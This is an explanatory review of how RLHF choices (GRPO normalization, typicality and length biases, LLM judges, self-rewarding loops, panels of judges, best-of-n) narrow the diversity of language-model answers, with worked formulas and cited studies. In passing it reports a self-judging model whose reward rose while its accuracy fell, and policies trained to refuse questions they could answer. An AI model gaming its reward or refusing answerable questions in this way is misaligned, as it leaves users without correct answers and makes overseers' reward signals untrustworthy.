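An exact tie is safer than a near-tie. If 16 stories have the same score, all their advantages are zero. If one scores 0.001 higher than the rest, its advantage is 3.87, the same as for the only correct answer among 16 attempts at a mathematics problem. Implementations often add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this has little effect unless the standard deviation is about as small as the constant.

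For a single prompt without a KL penalty, dividing by the standard deviation changes only the speed of training, because it multiplies every answer's update by the same number. If there is a KL penalty and it isn't divided too, it becomes weaker relative to the reward. In the group of near-tied stories, the division turns a gap of 0.01 into a gap of 0.89. At β = 0.1, the formula would then favour the better of two equally likely stories by about 7,700 to 1, instead of 1.1 to 1. These odds apply to only one moment in training, since GRPO recalculates the standard deviation for every group. But as the lowest-scoring stories disappear, the standard deviation shrinks and the division enlarges the remaining gaps even more.

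The division also changes how much each prompt influences training. Without it, a prompt whose answers score almost the same has little influence, as Razin and colleagues' result on reward variance suggests. With it, trivial differences between stories can count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers. Calibrating the reward model may not help, because if calibration shrinks all the margins on a prompt by the same factor, the division restores them.

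Training with verifiable rewards also favours common correct answers. When 15 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer's reward is 0.06 above the average. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this advantage to 0.26, which makes the feedback favouring common correct answers about four times stronger than it would be without the division.

A developer can avoid all this by subtracting the mean without dividing. GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with creative prompts allows a rough comparison of the two methods. RLOO, which normally compares each reward with the average of the group's other rewards and doesn't divide, barely changed the number of distinct kinds of answer. GRPO left almost the same variety, with 3.96 kinds of answer. That was 0.08 more than RLOO, and the standard errors were about 0.25. Embedding diversity differed by 0.001.

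So there is no sign that the division made the answers less varied, but this isn't a clean test. GRPO raised the training reward less, to 14.8, and the algorithms may differ in other ways. The experiment also didn't single out prompts with near-tied answers, where the division should matter most. A developer could isolate its effect only by training the same model twice on such prompts, with and without the division, and comparing the two versions at the same level of reward.

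## Which answers do learned reward models favour?

When several answers have nearly equal scores, a policy can end up repeating the one that scores slightly higher. It therefore matters which answers reward models favour when people have no clear preference.

### Twenty-five opinions on every answer

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people on open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto. For each of 50 prompts, people rated 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs of answers. Twenty-five people judged each answer and each pair, which gave 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. The raters often disagreed about which answer was better.

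The researchers then scored the same answers with six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. The table shows the Spearman rank correlation between each model's reward margins and people's average preferences. The correlation is 1 when the two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Reward model | All 500 pairs | 400 pairs rated most similar | 400 most disputed pairs |
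|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Skywork 27B | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Nemotron 70B | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Skywork 27B, version 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| QRM 27B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The correlations were weak even on the full set, and they fell for every model on the disputed pairs. On the 300 pairs that raters most often called similar, the correlations ranged from about zero to 0.21. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to equally good answers, which leads policies to overvalue one of them.

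The falling correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. Suppose a reward model makes errors of the same size on every pair and has a correlation of 0.40 overall. If selecting similar pairs halves the spread of people's preferences, the correlation drops to about 0.21, even though the reward model's errors are no larger. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the margins. A reward model that gave two equally good stories scores of 3.01 and 3.00 could have the same correlation as one that gave them 5 and 1. A better test is whether margins are smaller on pairs that people call equal than on pairs with a clear winner.

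The measure of disagreement is also flawed, because it treats ties as disagreement. For each pair, it takes the number of votes for the more popular answer, adds half the number of ties, divides by the number of raters and subtracts the result from 1. If all 25 raters call two answers equally good, disagreement is 0.50. If they split 13 to 12, it is 0.48. The "disputed" pairs can therefore include some whose answers every rater called equally good. The disputed subsets for the 1-to-5 ratings have a different weakness, since the smallest contains only 15 answers.

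Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, criticize the paper's separate claim that different language models give strikingly similar answers. They found that when two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, the pair still exceeded the paper's main threshold for similarity 20–32% of the time. Their critique doesn't cover the reward-model tests.

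The low correlations on the full set still mean that these raters' average taste explains little of how most of the reward models ordered the answers. If whatever determines the rest of the order is the same on every prompt, it could make a policy's answers more alike.

### A bonus for familiar text

One candidate is familiarity. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate answers favour text that feels typical. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have seen before, and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. They call this tendency typicality bias, and they model its effect on the reward as

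r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and log π_ref(y|x) is higher for text that is more predictable under the reference model. The weight α sets how much people reward predictability. The term ε(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the policy.

The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β). The typicality term contributes exp((α/β) · log π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining the two powers of π_ref gives

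π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1+α/β) · exp(r_true(x,y)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same, so only the power of π_ref matters. Without typicality bias, an exact tie in quality leaves the reference model's proportions alone. With any positive α, the policy favours whichever answers were already common, and it does so more strongly as β gets smaller.

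To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer in which both answers had the same correctness rating, and checked whether people rated the more predictable answer as more helpful. They measured predictability with two base models, which have had no post-training. α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5, both much too far above zero to be chance.

A result in *Artificial Hivemind* may support the same conclusion. Scores based on perplexity from 56 ordinary language models correlated with people's preferences between pairs of answers at 0.31 to 0.46, and all 56 did better than five of the six reward models. If those scores rank predictable text higher, people in this study also tended to prefer predictable answers.

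### Does the bias reach the policy?

In the coffee and tea example, the reference model suggests coffee 80% of the time. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. Even if people had no preference between the two drinks, typicality bias alone would raise the odds for coffee from 4 to 1 to about 10,800 to 1, nearly eliminating tea.

But Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If people respond to the average, an answer of T tokens gets a bonus of α · log π_ref / T, and the exponent becomes 1 + α/(βT). The table compares two equally good answers of the same length, one of which starts out four times as likely as the other.

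| Length of each answer | Exponent | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6.7 | 10,800 : 1 |
| 20 tokens | 1.29 | 5.9 : 1 |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 4.2 : 1 |

The sharpening between two particular texts therefore nearly disappears for long answers, but whole styles of writing can still become much rarer. Suppose half of a reference model's stories are conventional and half are odd, and the conventional ones have an average log-probability per token that is 0.5 higher. Each conventional story is much more probable than each odd one, but many more odd stories are possible, so the two styles can be equally common. The reward for the conventional style is higher by 0.57 × 0.5, or 0.285. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the style's odds by 17 and raises its share from 50% to about 95%.

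It is also unclear how much of α is bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and clear writing is often more predictable. Part of the estimated preference for typical text may therefore be a preference for better text, which would belong in r_true. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare answers that match on clarity and completeness as well as correctness.

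The estimate also describes human ratings, and a reward model may learn a weaker or stronger version of the tendency. Doubling the reward model's scores would double α, so calculating the exponent for a given training run requires knowing the scale of those scores. Developers also usually start reinforcement learning from a fine-tuned model, whereas typicality was measured with base models. If different answers are typical of the two models, the bias could favour answers that the reference model rarely gives, at least until those answers became common.

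As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this raised diversity to 1.6–2.1 times that of an ordinary prompt and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Trained models can evidently still produce varied answers. But the remedy might work just as well if something else, such as a small β, had made the answers less varied, so its success doesn't identify the cause.

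If raters do have this bias, a more accurate reward model won't remove it, because the model would learn what the raters like. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve a preference for conventional answers, and that collecting more preference data doesn't fix this.

### Length, formatting and stock phrases

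Length is the best-documented surface bias in reward models. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study that found a strong correlation between reward scores and text length. It also cites evidence that answers tend to get longer after reinforcement learning.

Some surface biases probably start with the raters. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare answers from two language models. It warns that some users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully. It also cites research showing that the beginning of an answer can sway people's choice too much.

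Reward models can also be sensitive to format in ways unrelated to raters' taste. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that many reward models become less reliable when the format of the reasoning changes. A good solution might then score lower in an unfamiliar layout than in a familiar one.

Stock phrases are harder to link to the reward. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a description of an iPhone case collection, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. Reward models that favour similar answers could produce this kind of overlap, but so could shared training data or training on another model's outputs. *Artificial Hivemind* doesn't determine which caused it.

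### Scoring a solution without the question

A reward model whose scores depended little on the prompt would be especially likely to favour the same features whatever the prompt. Xu and colleagues tested for this in four mathematics reward models, which predict whether a solution is correct, by removing parts of the input and measuring how much the scores changed. Deleting the question generally changed the scores less than deleting half the solution steps, and deleting everything except the final answer changed them most.

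They also used one of the reward models for best-of-n selection, with and without showing it the question. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the language model averaged 64.4% without selection. Using the reward model to choose from 16 solutions raised this to 66.5% when it had the question and 66.1% when it didn't. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, rather than whether it solves the problem.

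A less worrying explanation is that the solutions still contain much of the deleted question. All 16 are attempts at the same question, and a worked solution usually repeats the question's numbers and states what has to be found. The question also affected the reward models' scores when it was included. Pairing a solution with the wrong question changed the scores moderately, and replacing the numbers in the question changed them even more.

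These models can compare solutions without the question, but a question that contradicts the solution still affects their scores. Open-ended requests may be different, because a story rarely restates its prompt and the prompt may contain nothing to contradict. A reward model could therefore score stories almost entirely on how they are written. Researchers could test this by removing the prompts from a set of stories and checking whether their ranking changes.

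### When a bias narrows answers and when it shifts them

A surface bias doesn't always reduce variety. Suppose 10% of a reference model's answers use bullet points, β is 0.1, and the reward model adds a fixed bonus for bullets but is otherwise indifferent. The optimal policy uses bullets this often:

| Bonus for bullet points | Answers with bullet points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.22 | 50% |
| 0.44 | 90% |
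| 1 | 99.96% |

A small bonus makes the formatting more varied, because it brings a rare format closer to half of the answers. A bonus of 0.44 swaps the two formats' shares, so the formatting is exactly as varied as it was before training. Only a larger bonus makes the answers more uniform than they were at the start.

A large bonus for bullet points need not reduce the variety of ideas in the answers. If the reference model gives four ideas equally often and uses bullet points in 10% of the answers for each idea, the policy will still give the four ideas equally often, but nearly all its answers will use bullet points. A measure of formatting would show this loss of variety, but a count of ideas would not.

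The range of ideas narrows when some suit the favoured format better than others. Suppose the reference model gives four ideas equally often, but uses bullets for 50% of its answers with the first idea and only 10% of its answers with each of the other three. A large bonus for bullets then raises the first idea's share from 25% to 62.5% and cuts each of the others to 12.5%. The effective number of ideas drops from 4 to 2.9, although the reward model scores the ideas equally. A bias toward length could have the same effect if some ideas take longer to explain.

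The typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues propose is more harmful. Among equally good answers, it always favours the ones that the reference model already gives most often, so it can't just move answers from one format to another. Any positive α makes equally good answers less varied unless they start out equally likely.

Even a bias that shifts the answers to each prompt without reducing their variety can make answers to different prompts more alike, because a poem, a recipe and a piece of advice may all end up with the same length or layout. If several developers train reward models on preferences with the same biases, their language models could also become more like one another.

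### One score for people who disagree

Reward models can also favour some answers because of how they combine conflicting opinions. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied preferences that depend on hidden context, information that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is or whether the rater cared more about helpfulness or safety. They proved that ordinary preference learning combines these conflicting choices by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

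The majority's choice wins when there are only two answers, but it may lose when there are three or more. Suppose that out of ten people, six rank coffee first, tea second and water third, while four rank tea first, water second and coffee third. Coffee beats both tea and water 60% of the time, so it wins 60% of its comparisons on average. Tea beats coffee 40% of the time and water every time, so it averages 70% and comes out ahead.

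If the data contain every comparison equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives tea a score about 0.3 higher than coffee's. Its predictions then look like this:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first drink | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee or tea | 60% | 42% |
| Coffee or water | 60% | 78% |
| Tea or water | 100% | 82% |

No set of three scores can reproduce these people's choices, because the people belong to two groups with different rankings. If the reference model suggests all three drinks equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy suggests tea about 21 times as often as coffee, although most people would rather have coffee. Tea, the compromise, crowds out the majority's first choice, whereas in preference collapse the majority's choice crowds out the minority's.

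Distributional preference learning addresses this by estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A story that everyone finds pleasant could get the same single score as one that half the readers love and half dislike, but a distribution would show that the second story divides people. Siththaranjan and colleagues reported that their method detected hidden context in preference data and made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

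Knowing that people disagree doesn't by itself make a policy's answers more varied, because a developer still has to turn the distribution into a reward. Averaging it would bring back the original problem. A cautious developer might score each answer by its least satisfied readers' opinion, but that would favour the pleasant story over the divisive one and could make the policy's stories blander.

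Some apparent disagreement between annotators may come from arbitrary ratings rather than different tastes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that annotators sometimes have no real preference, especially about greetings and routine facts, but give a rating because the task requires one. It recommends letting them answer "unsure". Without that option, a reward model can't distinguish arbitrary ratings from real differences of opinion.

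Majority votes don't solve this when opinions are close. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when raters agree little more than they would by chance, the majority vote depends on which raters happened to take part. If 55% of people prefer one story, a panel of three will choose the other story 43% of the time, and a panel of 25 will do so about 31% of the time. A reward model trained on such votes would learn many of these chance results as if they were real preferences.

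Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained language models on everyday decisions in which two reasonable actions reflect opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, favouring one side in each run. In some of the RLHF runs, they reversed the preference on 25% or 45% of the training questions to imitate disagreement. They report that the favoured side became increasingly dominant across their training set-ups, including on topics that the models hadn't trained on.

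The models also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt told them to. Dierking and colleagues found that most of these failures happened on questions where the model could no longer identify which action matched the requested value. Much less often, the model identified the action correctly but did not choose it. Further training on identifying the matching action restored much of the lost ability and left the model's usual answers mostly unchanged. These experiments suggest that a reward favouring one view can make the alternatives harder to get, even for users who ask for them. However, the training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiments don't show how often this happens in released models.

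## What happens when a language model supplies the reward?

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often replace them with a judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. A judge can also write answers, and if it gives higher scores to text that resembles its own writing, training will pull the policy toward the judge's style. Policies trained with the same judge may then become more alike.

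### How a judge becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model acts as the judge and labels the preference pairs. In Constitutional AI, an influential early version, a model writes two answers and an AI evaluator picks one. Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF as replacing the probability that people prefer an answer with the probability that the judge prefers it. Developers can use the labels to train a reward model or to train the policy directly. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) sampled 16 answers to each prompt, had a judge compare them in a knockout tournament, and used the two best and two worst as pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO).

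A judge can also score answers directly during reinforcement learning. The reward might be a rating from 1 to 5, or the probability that the judge answers "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. For open-ended tasks, developers often add a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), an answer earns a criterion's weight if the judge decides that it meets the criterion. With three criteria worth 3, 2 and 1 points, only seven totals would be possible, so many answers would tie, and tied answers would keep the same proportions to each other as in the reference model.

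In a self-rewarding loop, the policy judges its own answers, trains on the results and repeats the process.

AI feedback can match human feedback on quality. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a summarization model trained on AI labels beat one trained on human labels 53% of the time. It attributes this to the consistency of AI labels, which avoid the disagreements between human annotators. That consistency could reduce variety, because a judge that always picks the majority's answer hides the disagreement that keeps Bradley-Terry margins small. But a win rate doesn't measure variety, so this comparison can't show which kind of feedback narrows a policy more.

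### When the reward includes the judge's own probabilities

Suppose a judge's score combines the real quality of an answer, q, with how likely the judge would be to write it:

r(x,y) = q(x,y) + α · log π_judge(y|x).

The optimal policy is then

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · π_judge(y|x)^(α/β) · exp(q(x,y)/β).

The typicality bias proposed for human raters has the same form, but uses the reference model's probabilities instead of the judge's. A judge can pull the policy toward answers that the reference model rarely gives, which the typicality bias cannot do.

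Suppose coffee and tea are equally good suggestions. The reference model suggests coffee 80% of the time, while the judge would suggest tea 80% of the time. The optimal policy depends on α/β:

| α/β | Coffee : tea |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 : 20 |
| 0.5 | 67 : 33 |
| 1 | 50 : 50 |
| 2 | 20 : 80 |
| 5 | 0.4 : 99.6 |

A small α/β makes the policy more varied, but a large one makes the policy suggest almost nothing but tea. If the judge were the reference model, it would favour coffee too, and the odds for coffee at α/β = 5 would be 4⁶, or about 4,100 to 1.

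If the judge responds to the average log-probability per token, the pull on long answers mainly affects writing style, as with typicality bias.

### Do judges favour text they find predictable?

Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4 significantly preferred its own answers. They also found that language models rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the models had written it. They concluded that models prefer their own text because it is familiar to them.

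A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used other language models as reference judges and found that self-preference depends partly on the style of the answers and on the judge's post-training data. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did, even after corrections for presentation order and generous scoring.

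*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reached a different conclusion. Its judges evaluated their own selections, a design that removed stylistic cues. Self-preference was no longer significant after controls for selection quality and judge severity, but changing an item's source label still changed its score. The paper argues that familiarity can't explain this effect. Familiarity may still matter in ordinary prose, because removing stylistic cues also removes much of what could make one model's text more predictable than another's.

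Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, asked whether training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. After training, OLMo-2's stories were 7–9% less surprising per token, and Zephyr's were 24–25% less, as measured by a base model from the other family.

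When judges were asked which story was better, training didn't raise any judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one by even a percentage point. With only ten prompts, the data can't rule out an increase of up to about 2.7 points on an average pair. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length and display order, and unreliable when asked which story was more creative. One Zephyr judge chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time.

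Even a slight preference could matter when β is small. OLMo-2's base model favoured the more predictable of two stories by about 2.6 points on an average pair, which corresponds to a reward margin of about 0.1. If two styles of story started out equally common, that margin would make one tens of thousands of times as common as the other at β = 0.01. But Zephyr's judges showed no such preference, and most of their estimates slightly favoured the less predictable story.

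*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five reward models built from language models gave higher or lower scores to answers that resembled particular language models' styles. It also cites evidence that reward models rank answers from models that share their base model slightly higher on average.

### What a policy learns from its judge

A biased judge affects variety only if the bias reaches the trained policy. Yue and Vance (2026) ran the most detailed test of this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, with 814 reinforcement learning experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The experiments differed only in the source of the verdicts, which was an answer key, one of several judges, or a set of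 verdicts that the researchers had edited by hand.

At first the judges accepted too many wrong answers, so the researchers raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, a Qwen judge accepted an answer only if it put the probability that the answer was correct above 0.98. It gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so that answer received no reward, just as a wrong answer would.

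Among its 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of new questions about former-state capitals it had known. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused. Llama could still produce many different answers, but it had given the same reply to all the questions it refused.

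To check the cause, Yue and Vance took another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of unseen questions about the capitals of former states when none of the 12 answers were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. The trained model also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than its judge did. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones, while the model trained on its verdicts refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

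When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy usually learned it for that question alone, but changes in the form of answers carried over to other questions. Policies trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs, and training with one judge led Llama to answer in full sentences about twice as long as before. A judge's preferences about form can apply to any prompt, so they are the most likely to make answers to unrelated questions more alike.

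Other training runs also show changes in form. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with the same rubric and five different judges. Their length measurements for four of those judges, on a sample of health questions, varied widely:

| Judge used in training | Answers reaching 4,000 characters |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4% |
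| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% |

In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a policy answered some questions with a bare phrase before it was trained against a judge. After training, it put the phrase in a sentence, adding a median of 9–17 tokens, and became worse at using the language the user had asked for. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a judge calibrated for spoken style labelled pairs for a very small model. Training on 89 pairs raised the model's score for that style from 2.06 to 3.67.

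*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) matches the formula most closely. Its reward is the log-probability the judge assigns to the policy's text. Kim and Choi used a prompt or fine-tuning to give a judge a favourite animal, and had the policy write lists of invented words or numbers. They compared this policy with one whose judge favoured a different animal. In 17 of 46 valid set-ups, the policy's preference shifted clearly toward its judge's animal. The shift disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges.

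These shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7%, often without detectably changing the policy's answers. The researchers detected no transfer from judges of a different model family. Their design also cancels out the effects the two judges share, which make up at least 96% of the judges' effect on the policy. It therefore can't show how far training moves a policy toward a judge's general way of writing.

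The claim that self-preferring judges pull a policy's prose toward their own is an inference from the formula and from how judges behave in evaluations. Yue and Vance didn't test open-ended writing, and the main results of *Judging the Judges* concern quality and length. A fuller test would train one base model with several judges on open-ended prompts and measure how closely each policy's answers resemble its own judge's writing.

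### A policy that judges itself

Self-rewarding makes the formula feed on itself. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current policy. More generally, suppose the reward is α · log π_t(y), where π_t is the policy at round t, and all the answers are equally good. If the KL penalty ties each new policy to the previous one, then

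π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1+α/β).

The exponents multiply from round to round. If every round instead penalizes distance from the original model, the policy stays closer to the original proportions. The table shows coffee's share when α/β = 0.1 and the original model suggests coffee 60% of the time.

| Rounds | Tied to the previous policy | Tied to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
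| 20 | 94% | 61% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 61% |

The original model limits the narrowing only when α/β is below 1. Above that, the exponent keeps growing in both versions.

Experiments with repeated self-training match this account only loosely. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that selection biases and drift in self-generated labels tend to grow over successive rounds. *DIVE* (2025) found that a version of repeated self-improvement designed to preserve diversity produced more varied answers than the ordinary version on all six measures, and that the gap widened with more rounds. This shows that the choice of training data matters more as rounds accumulate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a model judging its own outputs.

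In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that evaluated its own solutions to grade-school mathematics problems improved at first. With longer training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Fixing the model's judgments of its own answers before training may prevent collapse. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 answers agreed, the researchers rewarded that answer during training. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". On average, the resulting models scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of models trained with an answer key, and none of the 18 runs collapsed. But this method rewards only one answer to each question, so although it suits questions about capital cities, it would be a poor choice for stories.

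### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges should cancel some of their biases if those biases differ. In the formula, averaging K judges replaces π_judge with the geometric mean of their probabilities. If one judge favours tea and another favours coffee by the same amount, their biases cancel exactly, but if both favour coffee, the bias remains.

Judges share many of their errors. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

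k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. Adding more judges with the same correlation ρ can raise the equivalent number only toward 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 in the first case and 4.9 in the second.

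These figures come from evaluation, but panels of judges have had similar limits in training. When Yue and Vance trained with a majority vote of five judges, the policies still refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals of former states that they had known. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, using several evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the late fall in accuracy.

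Liu, Harrington and colleagues got better results from two judges by ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most. This raised the score on a health benchmark to 0.347, from 0.307 when training on the plain average of the two judges. Training with each judge alone gave 0.296 and 0.338. Ignoring these answers might also protect unusual ones that only one judge dislikes, since training would no longer penalize them, but it wouldn't reinforce them either.

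### Rubrics and controls on style

A rubric written for a specific prompt can direct a judge toward what matters in that task. *Writer-R1* (2026) trained writing models with such rubrics. The models scored 0.863 for writing quality when the rubrics were built with the paper's more elaborate method, and 0.766 when they came from a single request to a language model. These scores don't measure whether the models wrote a wider range of stories.

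Rubrics may not remove self-preference either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, taking the rubric away didn't weaken the judges' preference for their own answers. The paper also cites evidence that self-preference persists even when the criteria are fully objective, and concludes that rubric design is not an effective way to control it.

The experiments closest to asking a judge to ignore style changed the judge's input or the reward instead. Hiding the models' names did little, and in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing them reduced self-preference by about 8%. A length penalty worked better. Liu, Harrington and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the penalty cut the share of answers reaching 4,000 characters from 43% to 0.2%, while the quality score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314.

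Fein and colleagues reduced length bias in reward models by finding a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponded to length and removing it. This caused no significant loss of accuracy. The same kind of correction didn't work well for the bias toward particular models' styles, which seems to be spread across many features. A developer may therefore be able to remove a reward model's preference for long answers but not its preference for answers that sound like a certain model.

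### Can shared judges make different models alike?

Suppose one developer's model suggests coffee 80% of the time and another's suggests it 20% of the time. Both developers train with the same judge, whose preference for coffee multiplies the odds of coffee by 256. After training, the first model suggests coffee 99.9% of the time and the second 98.5%. The gap between them falls from 60 percentage points to 1.4. If the second developer had used a judge with an equally strong preference for tea, its model would have suggested coffee 0.1% of the time, and the gap would have grown to almost 100 points.

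This is hard to measure in released models because they have so much else in common. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping web data, similar architectures, similar training objectives and overlapping alignment methods as likely causes of the similarity between models. Related models also influence one another through training text. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on text from models related to the judge. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement is expected from independent models, and on which models and questions are included.

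Yue and Vance come closest to a controlled test, since they trained two different base models with the same judges. With the strictest thresholds, Llama refused to name 89–98% of the capitals of former states that it could previously name, depending on the judge, and Qwen refused 53–82%. When each model trained on its own earlier votes instead, Llama refused 11% and Qwen 9%. Strict judges therefore gave both models the same unwanted tendency to refuse, although only on short factual questions.

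The four judges came from different laboratories but often rejected the same correct answers. Of the correct answers that one judge rejected, 76–88% were also rejected by at least two of the others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. As judges improve, developers who choose them independently could still end up training their models toward the same preferences.

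## Does best-of-n cost less diversity than reinforcement learning?

Best-of-n uses scores from a judge or reward model to pick one of n answers from the reference model, whereas these scores are usually used to train a policy. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as common, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. At practical values of n, best-of-n should therefore usually preserve more variety. Much of that advantage comes from staying closer to the reference model, though. When best-of-n and the optimal policy move equally far from the reference model, they can preserve almost the same variety.

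### How likely is an answer to win?

Suppose no two answers have the same reward. For each answer y, let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than y, so the median answer has u = 0.5 and the top answer has u = 1. For y to win, one of the n draws must produce it and the other n − 1 must score lower. Any of the n draws could produce it, and each of the others scores lower with a probability of about u. This gives

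π_n(y|x) ≈ π_ref(y|x) · n · u^(n−1).

The approximation is close when each answer is rare, as long texts usually are. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact formula, u^n − v^n, where v is the share of answers that score strictly lower than y.

Since u is at most 1, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of n. With n = 16, only the top 17% of answers become more common. The best answers become almost 16 times as common, and the median answer becomes about 2,000 times rarer.

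A similar limit applies to kinds of answer. Even if every answer with a certain idea outscored all the others, best-of-16 could give that idea in 90% of its replies only if the reference model already gave it at least about 13% of the time. If the idea were rarer, more than 10% of the sets of 16 draws would not include it. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy could reach 90% with an idea that the reference model gives once in a million answers, if the reward for answers with that idea was 1.6 points higher than for the rest.

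The formula also gives the KL divergence from the reference model, which is the average of log(n · u^(n−1)) over the winning answers. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

Researchers had often treated this expression as exact, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, but the expression keeps growing with n. When they asked Gemma 9B, an open model, for the capital of France, the expression was already well above the true value at around 20 draws.

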